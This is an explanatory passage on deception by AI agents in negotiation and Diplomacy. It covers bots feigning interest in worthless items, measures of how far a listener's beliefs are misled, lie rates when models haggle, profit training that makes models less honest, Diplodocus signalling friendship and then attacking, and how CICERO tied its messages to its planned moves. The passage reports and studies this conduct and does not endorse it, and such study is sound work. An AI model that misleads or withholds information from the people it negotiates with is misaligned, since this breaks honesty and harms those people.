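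One conversation isn't enough to tell whether an honest opening would also have produced the same split. If the bot had begun by asking for the hats and offering the rest, the person might have accepted. But 6 points look generous after an offer of 2. If the honest offer had come first, the person might have held out for one of the hats, which would have left the bot with 5 points and the person with 8.

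The claim about the partner's belief has even less support. Rollouts pick the draft reply with the best average score in simulation, and reinforcement learning favours words that have led to good scores. Neither calculation includes a term for what the partner believes. The simulated partner is the bot's own network, which predicts the next words without being told what the partner wants.

The request for the books could have done better for reasons unrelated to belief. The hats alone and the hats with the books were both worth 10 points to this bot, and with only five simulations per draft, either request could have scored higher by chance. An extreme opening may also work as an *anchor*, which pulls the final deal toward it even if nobody is misled about anyone's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that opening anchors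 shaped agreements between language-model agents more than the agents' actual priorities did.

The network may still have developed some internal representation of its partner's beliefs, but Lewis and colleagues don't report looking for one. They would need such evidence to show deceit by their own account, since they write that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs". By the standard of Shi and colleagues, the bot had an objective, its score, and chose its words to raise it, but there is no evidence that it represented a misled partner as a way to do so. An experimenter could look for such evidence by giving the simulated partner the bot's true values. If the bot then stopped asking for worthless items, its requests would have depended on the partner's ignorance.

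Park and colleagues, who list the 2017 bots among their examples, can reply that a bot's lack of a theory of mind does not make the person it misleads any better off. If a tactic earns more because it misleads people, training will strengthen it, just as approval strengthened the robot hand's trick. This answers the objection about intention, but the behavioural definition still requires false beliefs and a systematic pattern. Lewis and colleagues did not measure what their bots' partners believed, and Park and colleagues rely on Lewis and colleagues' paper. The claim that the bots learned to deceive is therefore plausible but unproven under either definition.

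### Measuring what the listener believes

Tests of AI deception mostly check for false statements, so they would miss the request for the books. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks. All of them covered false statements, but only nine covered omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to measure the effect on the listener instead. One language model talks to another in one of four tasks: dividing the books, hats and balls of the 2017 game, persuading a buyer to visit a house, raising money for a charity, or giving advice on nutrition. A further model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes. The researchers' measure, *belief misalignment*, is

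$$M = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of true facts, $b_0$ is what the listener believes at the start, and $b_n$ is what the listener believes after the speaker's $n$ messages. The double bars denote the sum of the listener's errors. If a house buyer starts out wrong about one fact and is wrong about three after four messages, $M$ is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. A negative value means the listener ended up closer to the truth.

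Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings agreed more closely with belief misalignment than with four older measures. The table includes two of the older measures for comparison, with all scores scaled from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Dividing goods | House | Charity | Nutrition | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
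| Share of messages judged to give false information | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The 2017 game ranks as the most deceptive of the four tasks when deception is measured by suspicious messages, but as the least deceptive when it is measured by listeners' beliefs. Perhaps many of the suspicious messages failed to mislead. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26 percent of their turns, matches the average share of messages judged deceptive across the four tasks and is not the share of turns in which a listener came to believe something false.

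Belief misalignment can also miss feigned interest, because it depends only on the first and last beliefs, and the changes in between cancel out. Suppose the person in the 2017 conversation began with a 50 percent suspicion that the bot wanted the books. The first demand might have raised it to 90 percent and the concession lowered it to 20. The measure would then be $(0.2-0.5)/2 = -0.15$, so the bot would appear to have informed its partner, even if it won the hats because of the temporary false belief.

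The scaling also makes the averages hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues report that raw scores in the house task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If they rescaled that range linearly to 0–1, a conversation that changed no beliefs would score 0.67, and the average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers usually ended up better informed than they started. The scores can still be used to rank models and prompts, but a score of 0.42 does not mean that models deceived people 42 percent of the time.

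Even the rankings look odd in the 2017 game. Without special instructions, the eight models' deception scores ranged from 0.11 for a Mistral model to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. Telling the models to lie raised the scores of six of them, but telling them to be honest raised the scores of all seven with a reported result, in some cases only very slightly. The researchers suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful. It is also possible that the measure reflects something other than deception in this game. The models reached a deal 99.8 percent of the time, far more often than the 2017 bots did with people. All eight models are well behind those of late 2026.

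Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to reduce belief misalignment, using reinforcement learning over whole conversations. The trained model scored 0.11 and the standard instruction-following version scored 0.49, a difference they report as a 77.6 percent reduction. The training and the test both used the house task, so the result does not show that such training would stop a bot from feigning interest in books. The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the scale, and the researchers judged the training by the same measure it rewarded.

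The trained model was more honest but scored lower on the task, at 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the standard version. A simpler method, imitating a filtered set of conversations, lowered belief misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task score at 0.52.

### Whether deception pays

Lewis and colleagues assumed that feigned interest helped their bots, but later studies allow a more direct check on whether misleading the other side helps. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had an AI judge look for lies in negotiations between models. The lie rate was 39.9 percent for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.9 percent for GPT-5.2, but only 11.3 percent for Grok-4, which also negotiated competitively. Lying was often more common when only a price was at stake, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, was 50.4 percent in price haggling and 23.3 percent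 in negotiations over several terms.

Models that lied more often than their opponents tended to claim more of the surplus, but the link was weak. Compared with equal lie rates, the largest possible gap, where one side always lies and the other never does, was associated with a gain of only about 3 percentage points in the share claimed. This is a correlation, and models that lie more may differ in other ways that help them.

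*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examined honesty and profit together. A buyer and a seller each had a private limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message. In some games, one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range. A judge, GPT-5.2, rated the informed side's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. Outright lies scored 0, misleading but technically true claims scored 1, withholding information scored 2, and being fully helpful even at its own expense scored 4.

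All five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the informed side. Most rarely lied outright, but they misled and withheld information. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller presented $1.95 as a fair price for goods it would have sold for $1.29.

Economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, but with all five models the uninformed side got more, even though the informed side made misleading claims. Because the uninformed side didn't know the other side's limit, it usually opened with a demand beyond that limit, while the informed side made a more moderate opening demand. The misleading claims may still have helped, since the informed side might have done even worse if it had been honest.

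Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the only reward, and compared it with the untrained version on identical problems. The 2017 study did not make this comparison for honesty. Training lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A second AI judge distinguished lying from misleading differently but ranked the experiments in almost the same order. In a small human check, one of the researchers rated 20 games.

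The researchers then removed the messages and left only the prices. The trained buyer's price advantage shrank from about 22 percent of the surplus to 1 percent. The trained seller kept its high prices but closed only 2.5 percent of its deals, compared with 63 percent when it could send messages.

Part of the fall in honesty may therefore reflect the prices offered rather than the messages. The judge saw the whole exchange, and in one example from a model trained in both roles, the messages were the same bland pleasantries as before training, but the offers had become extreme. A judge that treats an inflated price as misleading will rate hard bargaining as dishonest. The request for the books raises the same difficulty. The trained buyer's messages clearly mattered, but the experiment did not measure whether they worked by giving the seller false beliefs.

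## Planning for human partners and opponents

Players cannot send messages in no-press Diplomacy, so the game isolates a program's ability to judge positions and predict other people's moves from its ability to write persuasively. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists some conventions by which players signal through their orders. They effectively declare war by positioning units for an attack, propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, and propose a draw by attempting a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

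### From imitation to search

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate people, using 156,468 human games of Diplomacy. Given the board, the previous turn's orders, and the player's actual orders for the preceding units, it predicted 61 percent of individual orders correctly. It predicted a player's complete set of orders 23.5 percent of the time. With this accuracy, it beat the best hand-written Diplomacy programs.

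The researchers then let a copy of DipNet improve through self-play. Its overall rating hardly changed, but it cooperated less well. They measured how often players supported another power's unit, and how often this support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Players | Support orders that help another power | Share of that help that is effective | Effective help as a share of all support orders |
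|---|---|---|---|
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Diplomacy players who could talk to each other helped one another no more often than players who could not, but their help was effective three times as often. After self-play training, DipNet offered help more often than before, but that help was half as likely to be effective.

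Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, kept the imitation of human play and added planning. On each turn, their agent SearchBot lists the most likely sets of orders for each of the seven powers and simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it shifts every power's probabilities toward the orders that would have scored better, a method called *regret matching*. To score an outcome, it plays two or three more turns by imitating humans, then estimates each power's final share of the points.

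SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on the site webDiplomacy. It averaged 26.6 percent of the points, compared with 14.3 percent for an equal share among seven players, and ranked 17th of 901 players. The researchers fixed and updated the program during the three months of play, so the result covers several versions. SearchBot was weakest near the end of games, when it sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop another power from winning.

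### Superhuman against one opponent, ordinary among six

SearchBot and the self-play agent in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) both relied on records of human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that started from random networks and learned only by playing itself. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, too many to check. DORA therefore learns to propose a short list of sets, finds an approximate equilibrium among them, and then varies the orders of neighbouring units to look for a better set.

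The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the full map and is strictly zero-sum. In 26 games against top players of this version, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. But an opponent that the researchers trained to exploit DORA beat it in 86 to 90 percent of games, so DORA had only approximated the policy that the minimax theorem guarantees.

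In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share was again 14.3 percent.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. For example, France and Germany may be able to take a province together if one moves in and the other supports the move. If both try to move in, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody moves. Self-play may settle on France moving and Germany supporting, or on the reverse. Either arrangement is stable because neither side gains by changing its order alone. But if France comes from one run and Germany from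 the other, both may have learned to support, and they capture nothing. Both agents may be excellent players among copies of themselves, but together they face the same coordination problem as the players in Schelling's card puzzle.

This experiment used SearchBot as a stand-in for people. A year later, DORA played 50 games against real people in a tournament for its successor, Diplodocus. Its average score was 13 percent, with a standard error of 3 points, which is close to an equal share. But although DORA had beaten top players one against one, it ranked only 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, in a field that included beginners.

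In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review games without knowing which agent had played. One noted that DORA, as Turkey, repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, and did not account for vindictiveness. Another saw it attack too many neighbours at once, without allowing for the chance that they would turn against it. Self-play would have given DORA little practice against people who hold grudges, since copies of it presumably do not.

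Starting from human play is not enough to prevent this. The 2021 researchers also trained an agent that began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. It averaged 36.3 percent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 percent among six DORAs. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such agents predict people's orders. The agent that started from human play predicted 37.8 percent correctly, and DORA predicted 29.1 percent. The agent had drifted away from human play during training, and nothing in the training corrected this.

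### How piKL keeps a planner close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' remedy, *piKL*, makes unusual behaviour costly. It begins with an *anchor policy* $\tau$, a model of how people usually play, which comes from imitation. The planner then assumes that each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

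Here $u_i$ is the player's expected value when the others play $\pi_{-i}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far a policy departs from the anchor. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as the policy puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

In Diplomacy an action is a complete set of orders for one turn. In the form that Bakhtin and colleagues give in the CICERO paper, the calculation runs as follows:

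1. The imitation network proposes likely actions for every player and supplies their anchor probabilities $\tau(a)$.
2. For each action, the planner computes $Q(a)$, its expected value given the current prediction of what the other players will do.
3. It gives each action a new probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.
4. It averages the new probabilities with those of all earlier rounds. In round $t$ the new ones get a weight of $1/t$ and the old average gets $(t-1)/t$.
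5. It returns to step 2 with the updated predictions, because each player's best action depends on everyone else's.

The formula in step 3 follows from the goal. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so $Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the formula.

Suppose a player has two actions. People choose the usual one, worth 0.3, 80 percent of the time and the unusual one, worth 0.5, 20 percent of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ the usual action gets a weight of $0.8\,e^{0.3} \approx 1.08$ and the unusual one $0.2\,e^{0.5} \approx 0.33$, so the unusual action's probability is $0.33/1.41$, or about 23 percent.

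| $\lambda$ | Probability of the better but unusual action | What this assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | They follow habit and hardly respond to the better result |
| 0.1 | 65% | They usually find the better action, but habit still holds many back |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | They calculate well, and habit matters only when values are nearly equal |

The two actions are equally likely at a $\lambda$ of about 0.14. These values of $\lambda$ depend on the gap in value between the actions, which is large in this example. Gray and colleagues print a SearchBot calculation in which the best five openings for Germany differ in value by less than 0.005. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the unusual action would be chosen only 22 percent of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 40 percent at $\lambda = 0.01$. It would become nearly certain only when $\lambda$ fell to about 0.001.

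That helps to explain Jacob and colleagues' results in no-press Diplomacy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it did better than search without an anchor, by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. A light pull toward human play made the agent slightly stronger, at least among programs that had learned from people.

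Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL approaches an equilibrium of the altered game, which penalises players for departing from the anchor. Experiments have to test whether people behave as if they were playing that game. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL reduces to *quantal response equilibrium*, an economic model in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A human anchor adds people's habits, including arbitrary ones such as who moves and who supports. The same idea also works in purely cooperative games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies it to the card game Hanabi, again with a fixed anchor, so that training cannot drift away from human conventions. CICERO later used a version of piKL whose anchor also depends on the players' conversations.

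### Diplodocus against people

Diplodocus brings piKL into self-play. A single $\lambda$ assumes that all players stick equally closely to typical human play, but beginners and experts differ in this. Diplodocus therefore draws every player's $\lambda$ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in each round of planning. It then chooses its own orders with $\lambda = 0.0001$, which leaves it almost free to take the most valuable action. Its planning thus assumes that other players partly follow human habits and expect it to do the same, although its own orders follow them much less. On the first turn it uses higher values throughout, which makes its openings more varied and humanlike.

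The agent plans in a similar way during training, with a fixed anchor, so it learns the value of a position when competent, human-like players continue from it. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with players at $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with players at 0.01 and 0.1. For comparison, they built BRBot, which learned the best reply to pure imitation. This amounts to assuming that other people will keep making the average player's blunders.

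For the tournament, the researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, who played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program, but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion.

| Participant | Rank | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
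| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the power each participant played. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot in games with people. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and this comparison matters most for self-play. Diplodocus clearly outperformed BRBot in a separate test with a mixed population of programs. Its two versions averaged 29 and 28 percent and BRBot averaged 18 percent, with standard errors of about 1 point.

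All three experts picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as their preferred ally, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, though they had reviewed different games. Their views on cooperation were just as mixed, so the high score is better evidence that Diplodocus predicts people well than that it makes a good ally.

### Zijlstra's account of playing against it

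Expert Diplomacy player and CICERO co-author Markus Zijlstra describes his games against Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mostly fleets early in the game and sent them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets cannot enter inland provinces such as Munich, so this left Germany's western side open to France. Zijlstra reports that most French players did not attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them.

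DORA might have found the same opening, but it would have had no particular basis for predicting that France would hold back. The opening makes sense only with a good estimate of how people will react. It was also somewhat familiar from human play. When SearchBot built two fleets as Germany in 2020, the three-time world champion Andrew Goff called the build very aggressive but "a good indication move" in a game without messages. Zijlstra thinks experienced players, himself included, could raise their average score with Diplodocus's opening, but he still avoids it because it makes the whole game depend on one neighbour's goodwill.

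In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved early into one of Austria's home centers, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's in place. The support had no tactical use, and Zijlstra read it as "I want to work with you". When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls a crippling attack.

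This is one player's recollection of games he chose because they were memorable. Dharna and colleagues do not report how often Diplodocus gave such support and then remained friendly.

### Whether a move can be a promise or a lie

A support order is a slightly stronger signal than cheap talk, because the supporting unit gives up its own move for that turn. This sacrifice is small if the unit had nothing better to do, as Zijlstra suggests was the case here. A new fleet is a stronger signal. Italy cannot sail it into Vienna or Budapest, so building a fleet instead of an army removes some ways of attacking Austria. The commitment is weaker than the general's burnt bridges, because a fleet can still attack Austria's coast.

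Neither signal is a promise in the usual sense, because an order takes effect on the turn in which the other players see it and gives no definite information about the next turn. If experienced players treat repeated support as an offer of alliance by convention, a player who knows this and gives repeated support is communicating that offer to a neighbour. But the offer does not specify a move or a date, so an observer cannot check it against later orders as they could check "I will not enter Trieste this autumn". By the usual definitions, Diplodocus did not lie or break a stated commitment.

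Such a signal is evidence of friendship only if friendly players send it more often than hostile ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly neighbours give useless support on 60 percent of turns and hostile ones on 20 percent. A player who thought a neighbour equally likely to be either should, after one such order, put the chance of friendship at $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$, or 75 percent. If hostile neighbours gave support just as often as friendly ones, the estimate would stay at 50 percent. One of the three experts complained that BRBot signalled friendship to everybody and still attacked when it saw a chance. An agent with a human anchor can copy people's signals without their link to friendship, and a person who interprets them as if a human had sent them will then trust the agent too much.

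Deception does not require words, as Pluribus's poker bets showed. Zijlstra's game had two of its main elements, since he came to believe that Italy was friendly and Diplodocus gained from his belief. Park and colleagues' behavioural definition also requires that this happen systematically, which a single game cannot show. The belief may also have been true when he formed it. Diplodocus plans afresh each turn, and one expert criticised Diplodocus-Low for reconsidering its alliances every time. Cooperation may have been its best option until Zijlstra left himself open and attacking became worth more. A person who behaved like that would be an unreliable ally but would not have feigned friendship.

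The piKL formula allows two explanations of the support orders. If two actions have the same estimated value, the term $e^{Q/\lambda}$ is the same for both, and their relative odds depend only on the anchor. Diplodocus might then have supported Austria because people with idle units often support a neighbour. But at $\lambda = 0.0001$, an advantage in value of only 0.001 multiplies an action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If support improved Italy's prospects even slightly by making Austria less careful, that could have been enough for Diplodocus to choose it. Researchers could test between the two explanations by rerunning the position with a model of Austria that ignores Italy's past orders. If the useless support continued, its effect on Austria could not be the reason for it. If it stopped, that would be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues' sense, provided that the effect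 was a false belief and not just a friendlier Austria.

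## How CICERO linked its messages to its moves

Unlike Diplodocus, CICERO could promise Italy in plain English to support an Italian move into Bulgaria, and Italy could check the promise against CICERO's orders a few minutes later. A language model that only imitates human messages would write such promises regardless of which moves the program was about to make. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had a planner choose the moves and a language model write about them.

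CICERO's messages were linked to its moves through an *intent*, a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. The language model received the intent as part of its input. "Intent" is a technical label here and does not refer to a mental state.

### From the board to a message

In the paper's example, CICERO plays Austria. It has asked Italy to support its army into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. CICERO produces its answer as follows:

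1. It takes in the board, the recent orders and all its conversations so far.
2. An imitation network predicts what people would usually do in each player's place after these conversations.
3. The planner adjusts the predictions, because players tend to prefer moves that help them.
4. The planner picks CICERO's own orders, which include an advance from Vienna to Bohemia.
5. It picks orders for Italy to go with them, including support from Tyrolia for that advance. The two sets of orders form the intent.
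6. The language model drafts several replies that fit the intent.
7. Filters discard drafts that make no sense, contradict the intent or would cost CICERO points.
8. CICERO sends one of the remaining drafts. Here it agrees and adds that its army in Serbia has orders to support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

The process starts again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message. When time runs out, CICERO plays the orders it computed last.

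Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM three days after Meta announced CICERO, stress how much of this structure people designed by hand, at a time when most language systems passed everything through a single network. They also note that a human player would probably think in terms such as "If I threaten Germany, they may turn to Russia", while CICERO has no direct representation of such thoughts. It works instead with the probabilities and values of moves.

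### Predicting moves from conversations

The imitation network in step 2 learned from human games to predict all seven players' orders, using only the conversations that one player could see. On its own, it is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the network gave a probability of about 94 percent that England would carry an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had agreed to nothing, but the network now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85 percent. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to associate the thanks with the move without learning that the agreement causes both.

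An agent that only followed this network could be persuaded to give up its own territory. Meta's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a player who writes that they are glad CICERO has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. An imitating agent might then move the unit, even if that is a clear blunder.

The planner guards against this by running piKL with the imitation network's predictions as the anchor policy. A message can change the starting prediction, but piKL then lowers the probability of moves that would hurt the player making them. CICERO handles other players' lies in the same way, without a separate lie detector during play. If a neighbour promises peace but would gain a great deal by attacking, the planner raises the probability of an attack.

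Private conversations make the calculation harder. If CICERO, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the simulated France should not respond to that plan, because France has not heard about it. CICERO therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the conversation the two share. It considers up to 35 sets of orders for each player and runs 256 rounds of planning per pair. In each round, a faster network that ignores messages fills in the orders of the remaining five players.

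The six separate predictions do not account for agreements that other players make out of CICERO's view. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. CICERO has no record of which, but its predictions should still pair the French move with the matching German support. The planner therefore draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its predictions and gives more weight to those in which the players' orders fit together as they usually do.

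CICERO judges the resulting positions with a value network trained through self-play. The copies of CICERO played these training games without talking, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers instead anchored their play to a model of all seven players' combined orders in human games. If talks between France and Germany often lead to matching orders, the model can reproduce those orders without simulating the talks. In simulated games against six agents that only imitated people, CICERO averaged 32.0 percent of the points with this value network and 25.8 percent with one trained only on human games.

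### Choosing CICERO's own orders

Once it has predicted the other players' orders, CICERO chooses the set of orders $a$ that maximises

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here $u(a)$ is CICERO's expected share of the points at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. The imitation network supplies $\tau(a)$, the probability that a person in CICERO's place would give these orders after the same conversations. The logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the orders become less likely.

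Suppose one set of orders has an expected score of 0.200 and a probability of 60 percent under the imitation network, while another has an expected score of 0.204 but a probability of only 10 percent. The more usual orders gain $0.003 \times \log 6 \approx 0.005$ from the probability term, which outweighs the 0.004 they lose in expected score, so CICERO chooses them. If the unusual orders had an expected score of 0.210, CICERO would choose those instead.

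CICERO therefore uses the conversation to choose between orders of nearly equal value, and otherwise chooses by expected score. The rule has no separate term for promises, which affect the choice only by changing the predictions and $\tau$. For other players, CICERO draws $\lambda$ from six values, most of them larger than its own, which range from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for how uncertain the position is. So, like Diplodocus, it models other players as following habit more closely than it does.

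### Choosing what to propose

CICERO uses the orders it currently plans to give as its own half of the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximises its honesty and its ability to coordinate, though critics dispute how honest the result was. But a message based on a planned attack may warn the victim. The language model also had few examples of such messages, because human players rarely announce their attacks.

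CICERO cannot choose the recipient's orders, so the recipient's half of the intent is in effect a proposal. CICERO considers a set of orders for the recipient only if it passes two tests. The planner must rate the recipient as reasonably likely to play the orders, and a model of human conversation must rate them as reasonably likely to come up at that point. In both cases, the threshold is a tenth of the probability of the most likely option. The planner allows for players who calculate well, so orders that would clearly benefit the recipient can pass even if the recipient has not thought of them. Among the sets that pass both tests, CICERO picks the one with the highest expected score for itself.

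CICERO looks for the plan that is best for itself among those the other player might accept. Many such plans help both players, but CICERO does not consider the other player's gain when it makes the final choice.

CICERO's language model writes different messages when it is given different intents. In one position, CICERO played England and the researchers gave the model different plans. When the plan was to take Belgium, the model asked France for support into Belgium. When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it offered support and added that England would otherwise probably "poke" Holland.

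### Training the language model to follow a plan

The training data came from 125,261 games played on the site webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, containing 12.9 million messages. The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), already trained on internet text. They trained it further to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and the intent. During play they set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate better players.

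People do not attach intents to their messages, so the researchers had to infer them. The orders that the two players eventually gave would be misleading labels if the sender had lied or the players had later changed their plans. If many promises of support in the data were labeled with the attacks that followed, the model would learn to promise support whenever CICERO planned to attack.

The researchers therefore trained another network to work out which orders a conversation implied. In one example, England asks whether France would like England's fleet in the North Sea to support the French unit in Belgium. France answers that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The right label for England's question is that France stays in Belgium with English support, although neither player ends up giving those orders.

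To get such labels, the researchers showed the network the conversation only up to the message being labeled. They then added invented lines in which both players say they have entered the proposed orders, which made the latest proposal look like a settled agreement.

CICERO's developers also tried to train the labelling network only on truthful turns. They used a language model to estimate how likely a player would be to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest estimates. This filter catches promises that clearly conflict with the orders that followed. It is less likely to catch lies that the orders don't reveal, such as a false report of what Turkey said.

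Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages whose stated orders they had written down by hand. Each row in the table adds one change to the version in the row above.

| Labelling network | Labels that contain the stated orders |
|---|---|
| Simple version | 77% |
| Starts from a network trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| Sees the invented lines of agreement | 93% |
| Learns only from turns judged truthful | 97% |

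The largest gain came from starting with a network already trained on Diplomacy players' messages. Removing the suspected lies added 4 percentage points, or about eight messages in this small test.

Accurate intent labels teach the language model to write messages that follow the planned moves. If the labeled intent nearly always matches the message, it strongly predicts what the message will say, so the model learns to rely on it. During play, the planner's moves replace the label, and the model writes what a person with that plan would probably have written. Because the planner considers only legal moves, the model is also less likely to discuss impossible ones.

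Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations. They did not know which version had written each message.

| Information the model receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation, board and past orders | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
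| All of these and the intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Giving the model the board state improved the accuracy of its messages about the board more than any other change. Consistency with the plan rose most, by nearly 10 percentage points, when the model was given the intent. Nine of the full model's 126 messages still did not fit the plan. The experts had picked the situations because they were interesting, so the error rate may differ in ordinary play.

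### Filtering the drafts

The filters deal with the remaining errors. To detect nonsense, the researchers trained sixteen classifiers to tell real messages from spoiled copies, such as one with "Paris" changed to "Picardy", and from messages written by weaker models that saw less of the game. Some specialise in wrong numbers or mistakes with words like "can't". A draft fails if any classifier is confident enough that it is nonsense.

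In a test on 362 messages, these classifiers caught 83 percent of the nonsense. In CICERO's league games, they rejected 53 percent of the drafts. Strict filters can favour bland messages such as "ok", which rarely contain mistakes. The researchers chose the settings to limit this effect, and filtering shortened the median message in their test data by only 7.3 percent.

Another filter looks for draft messages that contradict the plan. A network estimates the probability of CICERO's planned orders before and after adding the draft to the conversation. If the draft makes those orders noticeably less likely, the filter rejects it. For example, a draft that promises to leave Munich alone would fail if CICERO was about to attack Munich.

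The researchers tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from earlier games, of which experts had marked 20 as contradicting their intent. It caught 13 of the 20 (65 percent) but also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24 percent). The share of contradictory messages fell from 2.0 percent to about 0.9 percent. Because the researchers set the threshold on the same 20 examples, the filter may have caught fewer in new games. It also checks only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so a false statement about next year or about a third player could pass.

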